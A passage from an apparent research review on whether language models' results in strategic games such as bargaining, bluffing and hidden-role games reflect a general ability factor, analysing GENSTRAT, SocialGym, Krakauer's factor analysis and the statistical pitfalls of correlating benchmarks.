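| Board game | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Market | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

Results in the three card games and bargaining correlate much more strongly with the 50-game ranking than with LMArena, while results in the market and the board game correlate equally with both. Perhaps the card games and bargaining share a skill with the benchmark that general ability doesn't cover, such as reasoning about hidden information. But Fable 5.1 alone causes much of the difference, since it ranks first in the board game and third in the market but sixth to eighth in the card games. With ten models and so few matches, the pattern could also be chance. The market result seems at odds with *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), where ratings on economic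 games had almost no correlation with the exam MMLU-Pro (−0.05).

On balance, an imperfect measure of general ability is the simpler explanation, and it is enough to account for the partial correlation of 0.90. GENSTRAT still shows that its own ranking predicts play in new games better than LMArena does, which is useful for choosing a model for such games whichever explanation is right.

A better control would use several non-game benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding, scored on the same models, and fit a structural equation model, the remedy Westfall and Yarkoni recommend. This factor model would have one factor for the general benchmarks and another for the games, and would estimate the correlation between the two factors after allowing for noise in every measure. Averaging the benchmarks into one number and repeating the partial correlation would not be enough. Even if the average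 correlated at 0.97 with general ability, we would still expect a partial correlation of about 0.53 under the general-ability explanation.

If that correlation were close to 1, the games would measure general ability, and if it were clearly lower, they would also share something beyond it. Ten models are too few for this test. The sample should include many models of about the same age and overall level, because otherwise the gap between strong and weak generations will dominate both factors, as it did in lmgame-Bench.

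### What the games have in common

One team designed all the games, which run on a single engine. In each game, a model reads a long rulebook in English, follows the state of play and picks a legal action. Some models may handle this format better than others, which would raise the correlations between the games even if skill at card play and skill at negotiation were unrelated. LMArena votes would reflect little of this difference. A bargaining environment built by another team would be a stronger test of whether the two skills are related.

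Each match is also a single deal against an unknown opponent, so a model has almost no chance to learn how the other player behaves. Knowing this would help little anyway. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by choosing the best action against a particular simulated opponent instead of the best action against the whole population. In every game the gain was at most 0.05 standard deviations of the payoff.

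A test with fixed programs as opponents suggests that models differ in more ways than these deals measure. Models' margin rose by 0.72 chips per game (0.19 to 1.30) when they were told the program's strategy. On five fully solved games, GPT-5.4 got about the best possible result when it knew the strategy, but its result was 81 percent of the way from the worst to the best when it didn't. The single deals don't test how well a model can work out an opponent's strategy over many rounds.

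A strong model can also lose chips by failing to anticipate its opponent. Astra leads the overall ranking but had a strength of −0.95 in one three-card game. It bluffed as the equilibrium strategy requires, but Llama called every bet, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. A player who remembered earlier deals would soon have stopped bluffing against Llama.

Every game has two players, so GENSTRAT also does not test whether models can form alliances, keep promises to several partners or find a traitor in a group.

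## SocialGym: bluffing, hidden-role and economic games against general benchmarks

SocialGym, a set of 22 games by He and colleagues, includes games for up to six players in which models form alliances or look for hidden traitors. Each game's rules decide the result, so no language model has to judge the play. The near-zero correlation between its economic games and MMLU-Pro is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that strategic tasks load on the general factor.

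### Five families of games

He and colleagues sort the games into five families. The ratings cover 18 games and exclude four that reward cooperation or coordination.

| Family | Games in the ratings | What the players do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Minority Game, Rock-Paper-Scissors | Choose actions at the same time, over several rounds, without talking |
| Economic | Bargaining, Bohnanza | Split tokens with one opponent, or trade cards among four players |
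| Bluffing | Liar's Dice, Skull, Coup, Sheriff of Nottingham | Misrepresent hidden dice, cards or goods, and catch others doing so |
| Hidden-role | Chameleon, Insider, Spyfall, Undercover, Resistance, Werewolves | Find, or belong to, a secret minority in a group that talks |
| Social strategy | Survivor, Dead Last | Build alliances to vote other players out |

The ten models are GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models ran with long reasoning turned off, so GPT-5-mini is the only reasoning model. None of the ten was among the strongest models of 2026.

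The tournament has 4,588 episodes, each a complete game. Every model plays every role against the other models, in about 54 episodes of each game. In the hidden-role games, one model fills all the seats of a team. He and colleagues compare the scores of opposing players and fit a separate Bradley-Terry rating for each family. The ratings use the Elo scale with a mean of 1000. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons.

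### Which families follow the benchmarks

He and colleagues compared the ratings with six outside benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning. ToMBench and FANToM test theory of mind by asking what characters in a story or conversation know and believe. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises when it would be wrong to share private information.

The table gives Spearman rank correlations across the ten models. The paper reports the correlations for the overall rating and three of the families. The rows for bluffing and social strategy were calculated from its published ratings and benchmark scores.

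| Rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 games | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-role | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Social strategy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Normal-form | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Bluffing | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Economic | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

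With ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero. Ratings in the hidden-role and social strategy games correlate at least this strongly with all four tests of knowledge and theory of mind, while ratings in the other three game families don't reach this level with any of the six benchmarks. The overall rating resembles the hidden-role rating partly because the six hidden-role and social strategy games supply 43 percent of the episodes.

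The game families that correlate with exam scores are those that depend on conversation. He et al. replayed Werewolves without its discussion phase, and GPT-5-mini's villagers won 30 percent of their games instead of 96. The gap between the best and worst ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. When each player got a private turn to reason in place of the discussion, GPT-5-mini's villagers won only 22 percent. So most of the difference between models comes from what the players tell one another, which is close to what language benchmarks already measure.

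Most models barely beat a random player in the bluffing and normal-form games. The median model is 32 points above the random player in bluffing games and 10 in normal-form games, compared with 205 in hidden-role games. These small margins are partly due to the rules. In Rock-Paper-Scissors and the Minority Game, where players try to pick the less popular action, no strategy can do much better than random play against good opponents.

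Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model and the last overall, comes first in three games, and in at least two of them its success looks more like luck than skill:

- **Sheriff of Nottingham.** Merchants declare their goods, may offer a bribe, and a sheriff decides whether to inspect. Qwen3-1.7B almost never smuggles and inspects 84 percent of bribed bags. GPT-5-mini inspects only 20 percent and takes the bribe, which earns it slightly more gold than an inspection does on average. But a smuggler who gets through gains about 5 gold on the sheriff, and the richest player wins.
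- **Insider.** A group must guess a word by asking yes-or-no questions, while one player secretly knows it. Qwen3-1.7B's citizens ask such poor questions that the insider usually has to say the word itself. One citizen then accuses the insider, the others copy the accusation word for word, and they catch the insider in 76 percent of the games in which someone finds the word. GPT-5-mini's citizens find the word together, so they have no such clue and catch the insider in only 26 percent.
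- **The Minority Game.** Here random play is an equilibrium, so a model gains little from reasoning well.

Results like these lower a game's loading on the general factor without showing that small models have some other strategic ability.

Keeping secrets is a better candidate for a skill that exams don't measure. He and colleagues measured how often a model's players avoid giving away the secret word in Chameleon and the secret location in Spyfall. These two measures correlate at 0.85 and 0.91 with FANToM and at 0.76 and 0.65 with PrivacyLens, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The skill is narrow, though. GPT-4o never gives the secret word as its clue in Chameleon, but names it in the discussion in 96 percent of its games while explaining whom it suspects.

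### Little agreement between the families

The game families also correlate only weakly with one another, which is evidence against a shared strategic ability. The paper states the 0.88 correlation between hidden-role and social strategy games, and the other values below come from its published ratings.

| | Economic | Bluffing | Hidden-role | Social strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-form | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
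| Economic | – | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Bluffing | – | – | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Hidden-role | – | – | – | 0.88 |

These ten correlations average 0.36, while the five families' correlations with MMLU-Pro average 0.49. Five question-and-answer benchmarks would normally correlate with one another much more strongly.

Even 0.36 overstates the agreement, because GPT-5-mini comes first in all five families. If one of ten models always wins and the other nine finish in random order, the expected correlation between two rankings is still 0.27. The ten partial correlations between families, controlling for MMLU-Pro, average 0.24, and none differs significantly from zero. In lmgame-Bench, by contrast, the games correlated slightly more with one another than with the benchmarks.

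A model's rating can also differ between the two sides of a single game. In Resistance, a majority must keep hidden spies off its missions. GPT-5-mini has the highest rating on the majority side (1296) but ranks in the middle as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B also ranks in the middle as a spy (1050) but has the lowest rating on the majority side (603). A single rating for Resistance therefore mixes the ability to deceive with the ability to detect deception.

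A separate experiment tested whether lessons from one game help in another. GPT-5-mini played ten games against itself, read the transcripts and wrote a strategy playbook, which it then saw at the start of later games. Playbooks written from the same game raised its rating by 51 points on average across Werewolves, Spyfall and Resistance, mostly because it played Werewolves better. Playbooks written only from the other two games lowered its rating by 13 points, which is within the noise. The same kind of transfer lowered Qwen3-32B's rating by 45 points. This is weak evidence against a shared skill, since written advice may carry tactics over badly even when the underlying ability is general.

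### Could noise explain the economic result?

The economic ratings may correlate weakly with exams only because they contain a lot of luck. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in a score that would remain if luck were removed. If two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, and their error-free versions correlate at $\rho$, the expected observed correlation is

$$r_{xy} = \rho\,\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}.$$

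Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of $\rho$. Spearman introduced this *correction for attenuation*, and *The reliability paradox* applies it to rank correlations, which SocialGym also uses. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) gives an example with 200 people and two tasks in which a realistic amount of noise reduces a true correlation of 0.78 to an observed 0.33.

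He and colleagues estimated reliability by randomly splitting each family's episodes into two halves, fitting ratings to each half and correlating the two rankings. Because the full data contain twice as many episodes as each half, they adjusted the correlation $r$ upwards to $2r/(1+r)$. For the economic games, the halves correlate at about 0.52, for a reliability of 0.68. Reliability is 0.55 for social strategy and 0.89 to 0.94 for the other three families.

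If we treat MMLU-Pro as free of noise, correcting for noise in the hidden-role ratings raises their correlation with it from 0.81 to $0.81/\sqrt{0.94} = 0.84$. If the economic games followed MMLU-Pro equally closely, their noisier ratings should show a correlation of about $0.84 \times \sqrt{0.68} = 0.69$. The observed correlation is −0.05, or −0.06 after correction.

Noise in the matches therefore can't explain the result by itself. Even with only ten models, a correlation of −0.05 or lower would occur only about once in a hundred times if the expected value were 0.69. A moderate correlation is harder to rule out. If the true correlation were 0.5, the expected observed value would be 0.41, and a result of −0.05 or lower would occur about one time in ten.

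The correction is also unstable when reliability is low. For social strategy games, it turns the correlation of 0.89 with MMLU-Pro into 1.20, which is impossible. Rouder and colleagues simulated tasks with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. The corrected values are therefore useful for checking whether noise could explain a gap, but they are poor estimates of individual correlations.

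The split-half method can't measure the effect of choosing these particular games. The economic rating uses only Bargaining and Bohnanza, which seem to reward different things. GPT-4o wins 76 percent of its Bargaining games but finishes Bohnanza with the second-fewest coins. The combined rating separates GPT-5-mini from the other nine models but can't reliably order any two of those nine. Without GPT-5-mini, the correlation with MMLU-Pro falls to −0.45, which isn't significant for nine models.

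The scoring of Bargaining probably matters most. Over ten rounds, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and both get nothing for the round if the responder rejects the offer. The player with more tokens at the end wins. A player who wants as many tokens as possible should accept an offer of four, but a player who wants to win should reject it, because the opponent would get six.

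GPT-5-mini accepts 81 percent of the offers that give it less than half and wins 56 percent of its games. GPT-4o accepts 22 percent of such offers. Across the ten models, those that accept more of these offers tend to win less often (correlation −0.57). The win rate therefore depends on whether a model tries to maximize its own total or its lead over the opponent, and a strong reasoner might choose either. GENSTRAT scored bargaining by how much a model earned, and found that these scores followed the ranking from its card games.

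The problem with Bohnanza is that many of the models can barely play it, as with AgentBench's card game. Players trade beans and plant them in a few fields, each of which can hold only one variety at a time. In 76 percent of the swaps, neither player gets a card that extends one of its fields, and four of the ten models play about as well as a random player.

### Haggling over a price

An older study of negotiation reports results more in line with the general factor. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) had six models haggle over one item in 1,737 rounds. The item cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency, and the buyer would pay at most 60. The seller won if the price was above 50, the buyer won if it was below 50, and the round was a draw if they had no deal after ten turns.

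| Model | MMLU (%) | HumanEval (%) | Wins as seller (%) | Wins as buyer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 92.0 | 68 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.9 | 82.6 | 60 | 63 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 90.2 | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 88.5 | 82.6 | 42 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 86.6 | 8 | 48 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.9 | – | 5 | 42 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that models with higher benchmark scores generally negotiate better, with GPT-4 Turbo as the main exception. They don't report a correlation. Calculated from their table, the rank correlation between the average of a model's two win rates and its benchmark score is 0.70 for MMLU and 0.41 for HumanEval, each over the five models that have a score. With five models, only a perfect rank correlation would be statistically significant, so these results are compatible with either a strong link or no link.

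The study also gave every model a personality to act out, which affected results almost as much as the choice of model. Sellers told to be competitive won 65 percent of their rounds, compared with 15 percent for altruistic sellers. GPT-4 Turbo's results changed least from one personality to another, and it sold at 43.7 on average, not far above cost. Its 8 percent as a seller may therefore come from a habit of conceding that the instructions didn't override. As in SocialGym's Bargaining, the result depends on the model's goal as well as its capability.

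### A withdrawn trade-off between empathy and bluffing

One study seemed to find that models good at one strategic skill were bad at another, a stronger result than independence. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, rated seven models on several games. In a game based on Dixit, a storyteller gives a clue to one of six scenes and predicts how confident the partner will be in its guess. In Strategic Claim, players make claims about a hidden number, may exaggerate, and can challenge each other. Ratings on the two games correlated at −0.95. In the first version of the paper, Pechon-Elkins and Chun interpreted this as a trade-off between empathic and adversarial reasoning.

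A revised version withdraws that finding. Each model had 1,024 tokens for its hidden reasoning and answer combined. Models that reason at length often used these up before answering, and the software then recorded a default move. In Strategic Claim, where the default was a claim of 1, 99.5 percent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 percent of GPT-5-mini's were defaults. These two models had the lowest ratings in the bluffing game and the highest in the storytelling game, so the apparent trade-off came partly from how the software handled missing answers.

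In the first version, the correlation stayed between −0.93 and −0.99 when any one model was left out. That check couldn't reveal a fault that affected two models and, through them, their opponents' ratings. After the correction, only four models have valid data on both games. Their correlation is −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun now say that their data can't answer the question.

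## How the choice of models and tasks changes the result

Removing the weakest model from GENSTRAT's ranking cut its main effect by three-quarters, and SocialGym tested mostly small models. The general factor's share of the variance can also rise or fall when the sample of models or the list of benchmarks changes, even if the relationships among abilities stay the same.

### A general factor that rises and falls

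Krakauer tried to track the factor over time. On five benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval, GPQA Diamond and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems), the first component accounts for 90 percent of the variance, but only 19 of the 39 models have all five scores. To compare periods, Krakauer left out GPQA Diamond, which raised the number of models with complete scores to 22, and analyzed each of the four periods separately.

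| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

Krakauer attributes the rise and fall to how developers built their models. In the second period, every lab trained increasingly large models on more data, so models improved at everything together. Then the labs began to specialise, for example in code. From September 2024, some released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. In Krakauer's account, these models split the general factor into depth of search, which helps with hard mathematics and science, and breadth of recall, which helps with general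 knowledge, simple arithmetic and routine programming.

The four-benchmark analysis can't fully support that description because it represents "depth of search" with MATH alone and leaves out GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark.

The printed eigenvalues also appear too large. The eigenvalues of four standardised benchmarks add up to 4, and three models allow only two components. If the first component explains 79 percent of the variance in the earliest period, the second eigenvalue must be about 0.83, but the printed value is 1.24. This is probably because Krakauer's standardising function divides by $n$ when computing variance, while the correlation formula divides by $n-1$. That would inflate every eigenvalue by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, which is 1.5 for three models and 1.33 for four. Krakauer's own appendix gives 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, which match the corrected values.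 The percentages don't change, because the factor cancels.

After the correction, only the last period has a second eigenvalue above one. It is 1.41 and accounts for 35 percent of the variance, but it is estimated from four models.

The percentages mean little with so few models. If three models had normally distributed scores on four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain 72 percent of the variance on average, and at least 79 percent about a quarter of the time. With four models, the average would be about 60 percent, close to the 64 percent in the table. The mean correlations of 0.72 and 0.43 are better evidence of a shared dimension, since correlations between unrelated scores would average about zero.

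The fall from 92 to 80 percent between the two middle periods is based on eight models in the first and seven in the second. With samples of that size, a drop in the correlation between two benchmarks from 0.90 to 0.73 is less than one standard error.

### Krakauer's own checks

Krakauer ran a permutation analysis on seven combinations of models and benchmarks. This is a parallel analysis that shuffles each benchmark's real scores among the models instead of drawing random numbers. It kept only the first component in all seven combinations.

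The second component came closest to the threshold in a six-benchmark battery that adds MMLU-Pro, where its eigenvalue was 1.49 and the threshold was 1.92. Only nine models have all six scores. Adding one benchmark and losing ten models lowered the first component's share of the variance by 28 percentage points, to 62 percent.

The test can't be applied to the last period, because four models and four benchmarks are too few. Krakauer acknowledges that the two-factor structure there is only a description. Elsewhere, the failure to keep a second component isn't strong evidence against one, since parallel analysis also discarded the game cluster in the invented six-benchmark example.

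A more informative check removes the effect of time. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date, then analysed the variation that was left. Release date alone explains 47 percent of the variance on GSM8K and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond. With its effect removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 percent on five benchmarks and from 93 to 81 percent on four. So some of the general factor comes from later models being better at everything, but most of it remains when models are compared with others of their time. This is the most robust result in the study because it uses all 19 or 22 models.

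Krakauer also removed the first component, after which seven of the ten correlations were negative and the mean was −0.24. Krakauer concludes that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, for example knowledge at the expense of code. Most of this pattern is an artefact of subtracting the component, as in the six-benchmark example. If five benchmarks load equally on that component and have equal leftover variances, their leftover correlations must average $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, whatever the models are like.

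MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests one cluster for hard reasoning and another for routine procedures. But in separate analyses of each period, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, so the hard-reasoning cluster depends on which models are in the sample.

Krakauer emphasizes a "great rotation" of the general factor after adding DeepSeek V3 to the five-benchmark sample. The factor turned by 6.4 degrees, compared with an average of 1.9 degrees when leaving out any one model. That is unusually large for a single model, but two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.994, so they would score models almost identically.

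Larger samples of recent models give mixed evidence on whether the factor has split. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found a single factor in 156 models that still explained 75 percent of the variance. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores, and predicted them from the rest using one, two or more factors. The error was smallest with two. A second factor therefore helps with prediction, but this result doesn't show whether reasoning models created it.

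In lmgame-Bench, the difference between reasoning models and older ones produced most of the general dimension, whereas Krakauer argues that this difference split the general factor. Both can happen, because a gap between two groups of models strengthens the general factor if one group is better on every benchmark and weakens it if each group is better on some of them.

### How much the models differ

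The general factor's share also depends on how far apart the models are. Suppose each of five benchmarks measures the same ability plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If ability has variance $V$ among the models in the sample, any two benchmarks correlate at

$$r = \frac{V}{V+1},$$

and the first component's share is $(1+4r)/5$. In a sample that runs from very weak to very strong models, with $V = 4$, the correlation is 0.8 and the share is 84 percent. In a sample of similar models, with $V = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.33 and the share is 47 percent. The benchmarks are equally good measures of the same single ability in both cases.

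This could explain why Krakauer's share fell from 92 to 80 percent without any specialisation. For four benchmarks, the same formula gives 92 percent when the standard deviation of ability is about 2.9 times that of the noise, and 80 percent when it is about 1.7 times. The share would therefore drop by as much as it did if models in the third period differed in ability a little over 40 percent less than those in the second. The average score also rose from 59 to 80 percent between the two periods, which leaves less room for models to differ.

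Models in a benchmark most often differ widely in ability because they were released years apart. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering many release years correlate more with other benchmarks that do the same. Its example is METR Time Horizons, which measures the length of tasks models can complete and covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench has results only for models released since December 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to rank some of them differently than other benchmarks do. Epoch AI also says FrontierMath's high correlations hide real differences between current models.

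The effect can make a game seem to measure a separate ability when it doesn't. Suppose two exams have scores from models of every generation, with $V = 4$, while only recent models have played a game, with $V = 0.5$. The exams correlate at 0.8 with each other but at 0.33 with the game, although all three measure the same ability equally well. This situation is likely because game benchmarks are often new and expensive to run. An analyst can guard against this mistake by calculating all the correlations on the same models.

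The right range of models depends on the purpose. Someone choosing between this year's best models for a negotiation needs correlations among similar models, where noise matters most, so each model has to play many matches. Someone forecasting how well the next generation will negotiate can use a wide range of models, as long as progress on benchmarks and progress in negotiation stay linked.

### How many of each task

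The mix of tasks has an equally large effect. The table shows the principal components for different mixes of ten hypothetical benchmarks. The benchmarks are question-and-answer tests and games, with correlations of 0.8 within each kind and 0.4 between kinds.

| Battery | First component | Second eigenvalue | Loading of each question test | Loading of each game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 question tests, 1 game | 76% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
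| 7 question tests, 3 games | 66% | 1.77 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| 5 question tests, 5 games | 62% | 2.2 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 1 question test, 9 games | 76% | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.91 |

The correlations between individual benchmarks are the same in every row; only the mix of exams and games changes. With nine exams and one game, the general factor looks strong, no second component has an eigenvalue above one, and the game seems to be a poor measure of ability. With five of each, the games load on the general factor as highly as the exams do, and a large second component separates the two kinds. With one exam and nine games, the exam seems to be the poor measure.

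A game's reported loading therefore depends partly on the other tasks in the analysis. This dependence probably also explains the drop from 85 to 66 percent between Ilić's preprint and the journal version.

Including near-copies of a benchmark has the same effect as adding more tests of one kind. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only one version of each benchmark and one setting of each model, because measuring the same thing twice could have produced the simple structure they found.

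Smaller details of a task matter too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, models solved the same text-based pattern puzzles once with eight options to choose from and once by writing out the answer. Here are the shares of correct answers for three of them:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
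| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |

GPT-5 ranks last in one format and first in the other, so a game could correlate quite differently with the same exam depending on whether a study had the models choose from listed moves or write their moves freely.

Grouping tasks by name can also mislead. Hardy and colleagues compared their factor structures with versions that assigned questions to benchmarks at random. The more flexible structures fitted well even with random assignment, so a good fit doesn't prove that the questions in a benchmark belong together. Anyone who reports a "strategic" factor could usefully run the same control by shuffling the labels of games and exams, refitting, and checking how much worse the fit becomes.

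### Empty cells

Almost every study of more than a few dozen models works from an incomplete table of scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos began with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6 percent of the cells had a score. After merging duplicates, they kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which raised the share to 23.3 percent. Requiring at least 20 and 12 would have raised it to 47.8 percent but left only 41 models and 69 benchmarks. Prediction errors were similar under all the rules they tried. But stricter rules remove benchmarks that few developers report, which often include new games and negotiations.

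Popular models tend to have scores on popular benchmarks, so the missing scores are not random. Some analysts, including Krakauer, drop every model with a missing score, which shrinks the sample and favours models from the years when all the chosen benchmarks were in use.

Other analyses fill in missing scores with estimates, and the estimation method can raise or lower a correlation. Suppose two benchmarks truly correlate at 0.5 and a random subset of the second benchmark's scores is missing.

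| Share of scores missing | Gaps filled with the benchmark's average | Gaps filled by predicting from the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Three-quarters | 0.25 | 0.76 |

Filling in missing scores with the average adds points that carry no information about how two benchmarks are related. Using predictions instead adds points that lie exactly on the fitted line, so the benchmarks look more strongly related than they are. Epoch AI estimates missing scores from similar models, which is closer to the second method. A factor analysis that uses filled-in scores should at least report how its result changes when it uses only pairs of measured scores.

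A third problem is that the scores come from different sources. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs can move a score by 1 to 3 points even with identical prompts, and that different testing software can move it by more than 5. Roughly half of their scores come from the model's own developer. Their best method predicts a hidden score with a median error of 4.6 points, about as small as the noise in such data allows.

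### Ceilings, floors and training for the test

A few points of noise matter much more when models' scores differ by three points than when they differ by 40. Krakauer calls a benchmark saturated when the leading models score above about 90 percent. The fitted curves for MMLU and GPQA Diamond level off at 94 and 92 percent, probably because some of the questions are faulty. Once a benchmark is saturated, the remaining differences between strong models reflect luck and testing conditions, so its loading on the general factor falls even if it once measured general ability well.

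Saturation may explain one of Krakauer's odder results, a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro. Strong models from 2024 already scored between about 83 and 92 percent on HumanEval, which left little variation that could correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Krakauer instead takes the result to mean that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent.

The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale. In AgentBench's card game, for example, many models failed for reasons unrelated to strategy.

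Krakauer points out that labs optimise for benchmarks, a feedback loop that human intelligence testing doesn't have. This training can create a correlation between unrelated skills, as in Epoch's "contingent" world. Suppose that exam skill and bargaining skill are independent, each with a variance of 1, and that each developer's targeted training raises both scores by the same amount. If that amount varies across developers independently of the skills, also with a variance of 1, the scores correlate at 0.5. If developers train only for exams, the correlation is zero.

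Training choices can also affect benchmarks differently. Hardy and colleagues estimated how features of a model relate to the general factor and to a specific factor for each of six benchmarks. Instruction-tuned models scored much higher on the factor specific to IFEval, which tests instruction following, and lower on the factor specific to MuSR, which tests informal reasoning. The association with IFEval was very consistent, but the one with MuSR was much less so. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to follow instructions may slightly harm looser kinds of reasoning. The data are observational, so instruction-tuned models may differ in other ways too.

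### How reliable a leaderboard is

Hardy and colleagues also measured how much of the variation on the Open LLM Leaderboard comes from things other than ability. They split the scores of more than 4,000 models by benchmark, architecture type, contributor (roughly, who submitted the model) and type of tuning. Benchmark difficulty accounts for 43 percent of the variance, and the contributor for about 9 percent, more than architecture (4 percent) and tuning (2 percent) together. Because the leaderboard contains so many near-copies, its 4,000 rows amount to far fewer independent observations.

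Their clearest result concerns the effect of size. They defined the reliability of a trend as

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\beta^2}{\beta^2 + \tau^2},$$

where $\beta$ is the average gain from a larger model and $\tau^2$ measures how much that gain varies from one setting to another. A value of 0.5 means that the gain varies as much as its own average size. For raw benchmark scores, the reliability was 0.53. For the general factor, with the contributor and the type of tuning held fixed, it was 0.97. The two figures come from different models, and Hardy and colleagues say that they are not directly interchangeable, but the gap is large. The general factor on this leaderboard behaves like a stable quantity that grows with size, whereas the benchmark-specific factors mostly don't grow with size at all. MMLU-Pro is the main exception.

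The order of the best models is much less stable. Rankings by the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's own ranking, but only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, although about 90 percent of that group stayed in the top 10 percent. Researchers who choose a dozen "top" models for a tournament of games would therefore get a rather different set depending on which ranking they used, and the correlations between games and exams could change as a result.

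Hardy and colleagues warn that bifactor models tend to exaggerate general factors in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do the same with language model data. This leaderboard also includes only openly downloadable language models that people chose to submit, and few of them resemble the systems companies use for long agentic tasks.

### Rating the tasks instead of correlating them

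The ADeLe Team, which developed the evaluation method of the same name, argues that these problems make factor analysis the wrong tool for AI. Factor analysis works for people because the population is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. AI models, by contrast, change every few months, and the available benchmarks cover only part of what they can do. If nearly all models of one generation have some ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them and no factor for it appears. The team blames the changing models and incomplete benchmarks for the conflicting numbers of factors found by Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Epoch.

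The team also argues that models can't be "jagged", meaning strong at some tasks and surprisingly weak at others, if they have only one to three abilities. This argument is less convincing, because factors describe how models differ from one another, and all models could be jagged in the same way. If every model were excellent at exams and bad at bluffing, a single factor could still fit their scores perfectly.

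Microsoft's *ADeLe* starts from the tasks instead. It defines 18 abilities, including attention, reasoning and several kinds of knowledge, and scores each question from 0 to 5 on how much of each ability it demands. A model's level on an ability is the demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success. The method predicts whether a model will answer a new question correctly by comparing the model's 18 levels with the question's 18 demands.

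Because the scales come from written descriptions, adding other models to the sample doesn't change a model's profile, though it would change the model's position on a factor. The method also explains why benchmarks with the same label give different results. Microsoft reports that a model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one.

Predictions for unfamiliar tasks were about 88 percent accurate for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Accuracy can look high just because a model gets most questions right, so a fairer measure is how often the method gives a question the model solved a higher chance of success than one it failed. Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure. On unseen tasks, the method scored between 73 and 85 percent for the 15 models tested, which come from only three families.

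The ADeLe scales also can't show whether a strategic ability exists, because the ADeLe team chose the abilities in advance. The team says that this choice matters little as long as the profiles predict well. The 18 levels may still be correlated across models, in which case the profiles would still contain a general factor.

Games are harder to rate than exam questions. An exam question makes the same demands on every model, but a round of bargaining is easy against an opponent that accepts any offer and hard against one that bluffs well. To apply ADeLe to GENSTRAT or SocialGym, raters would have to rate each game together with its opponent.
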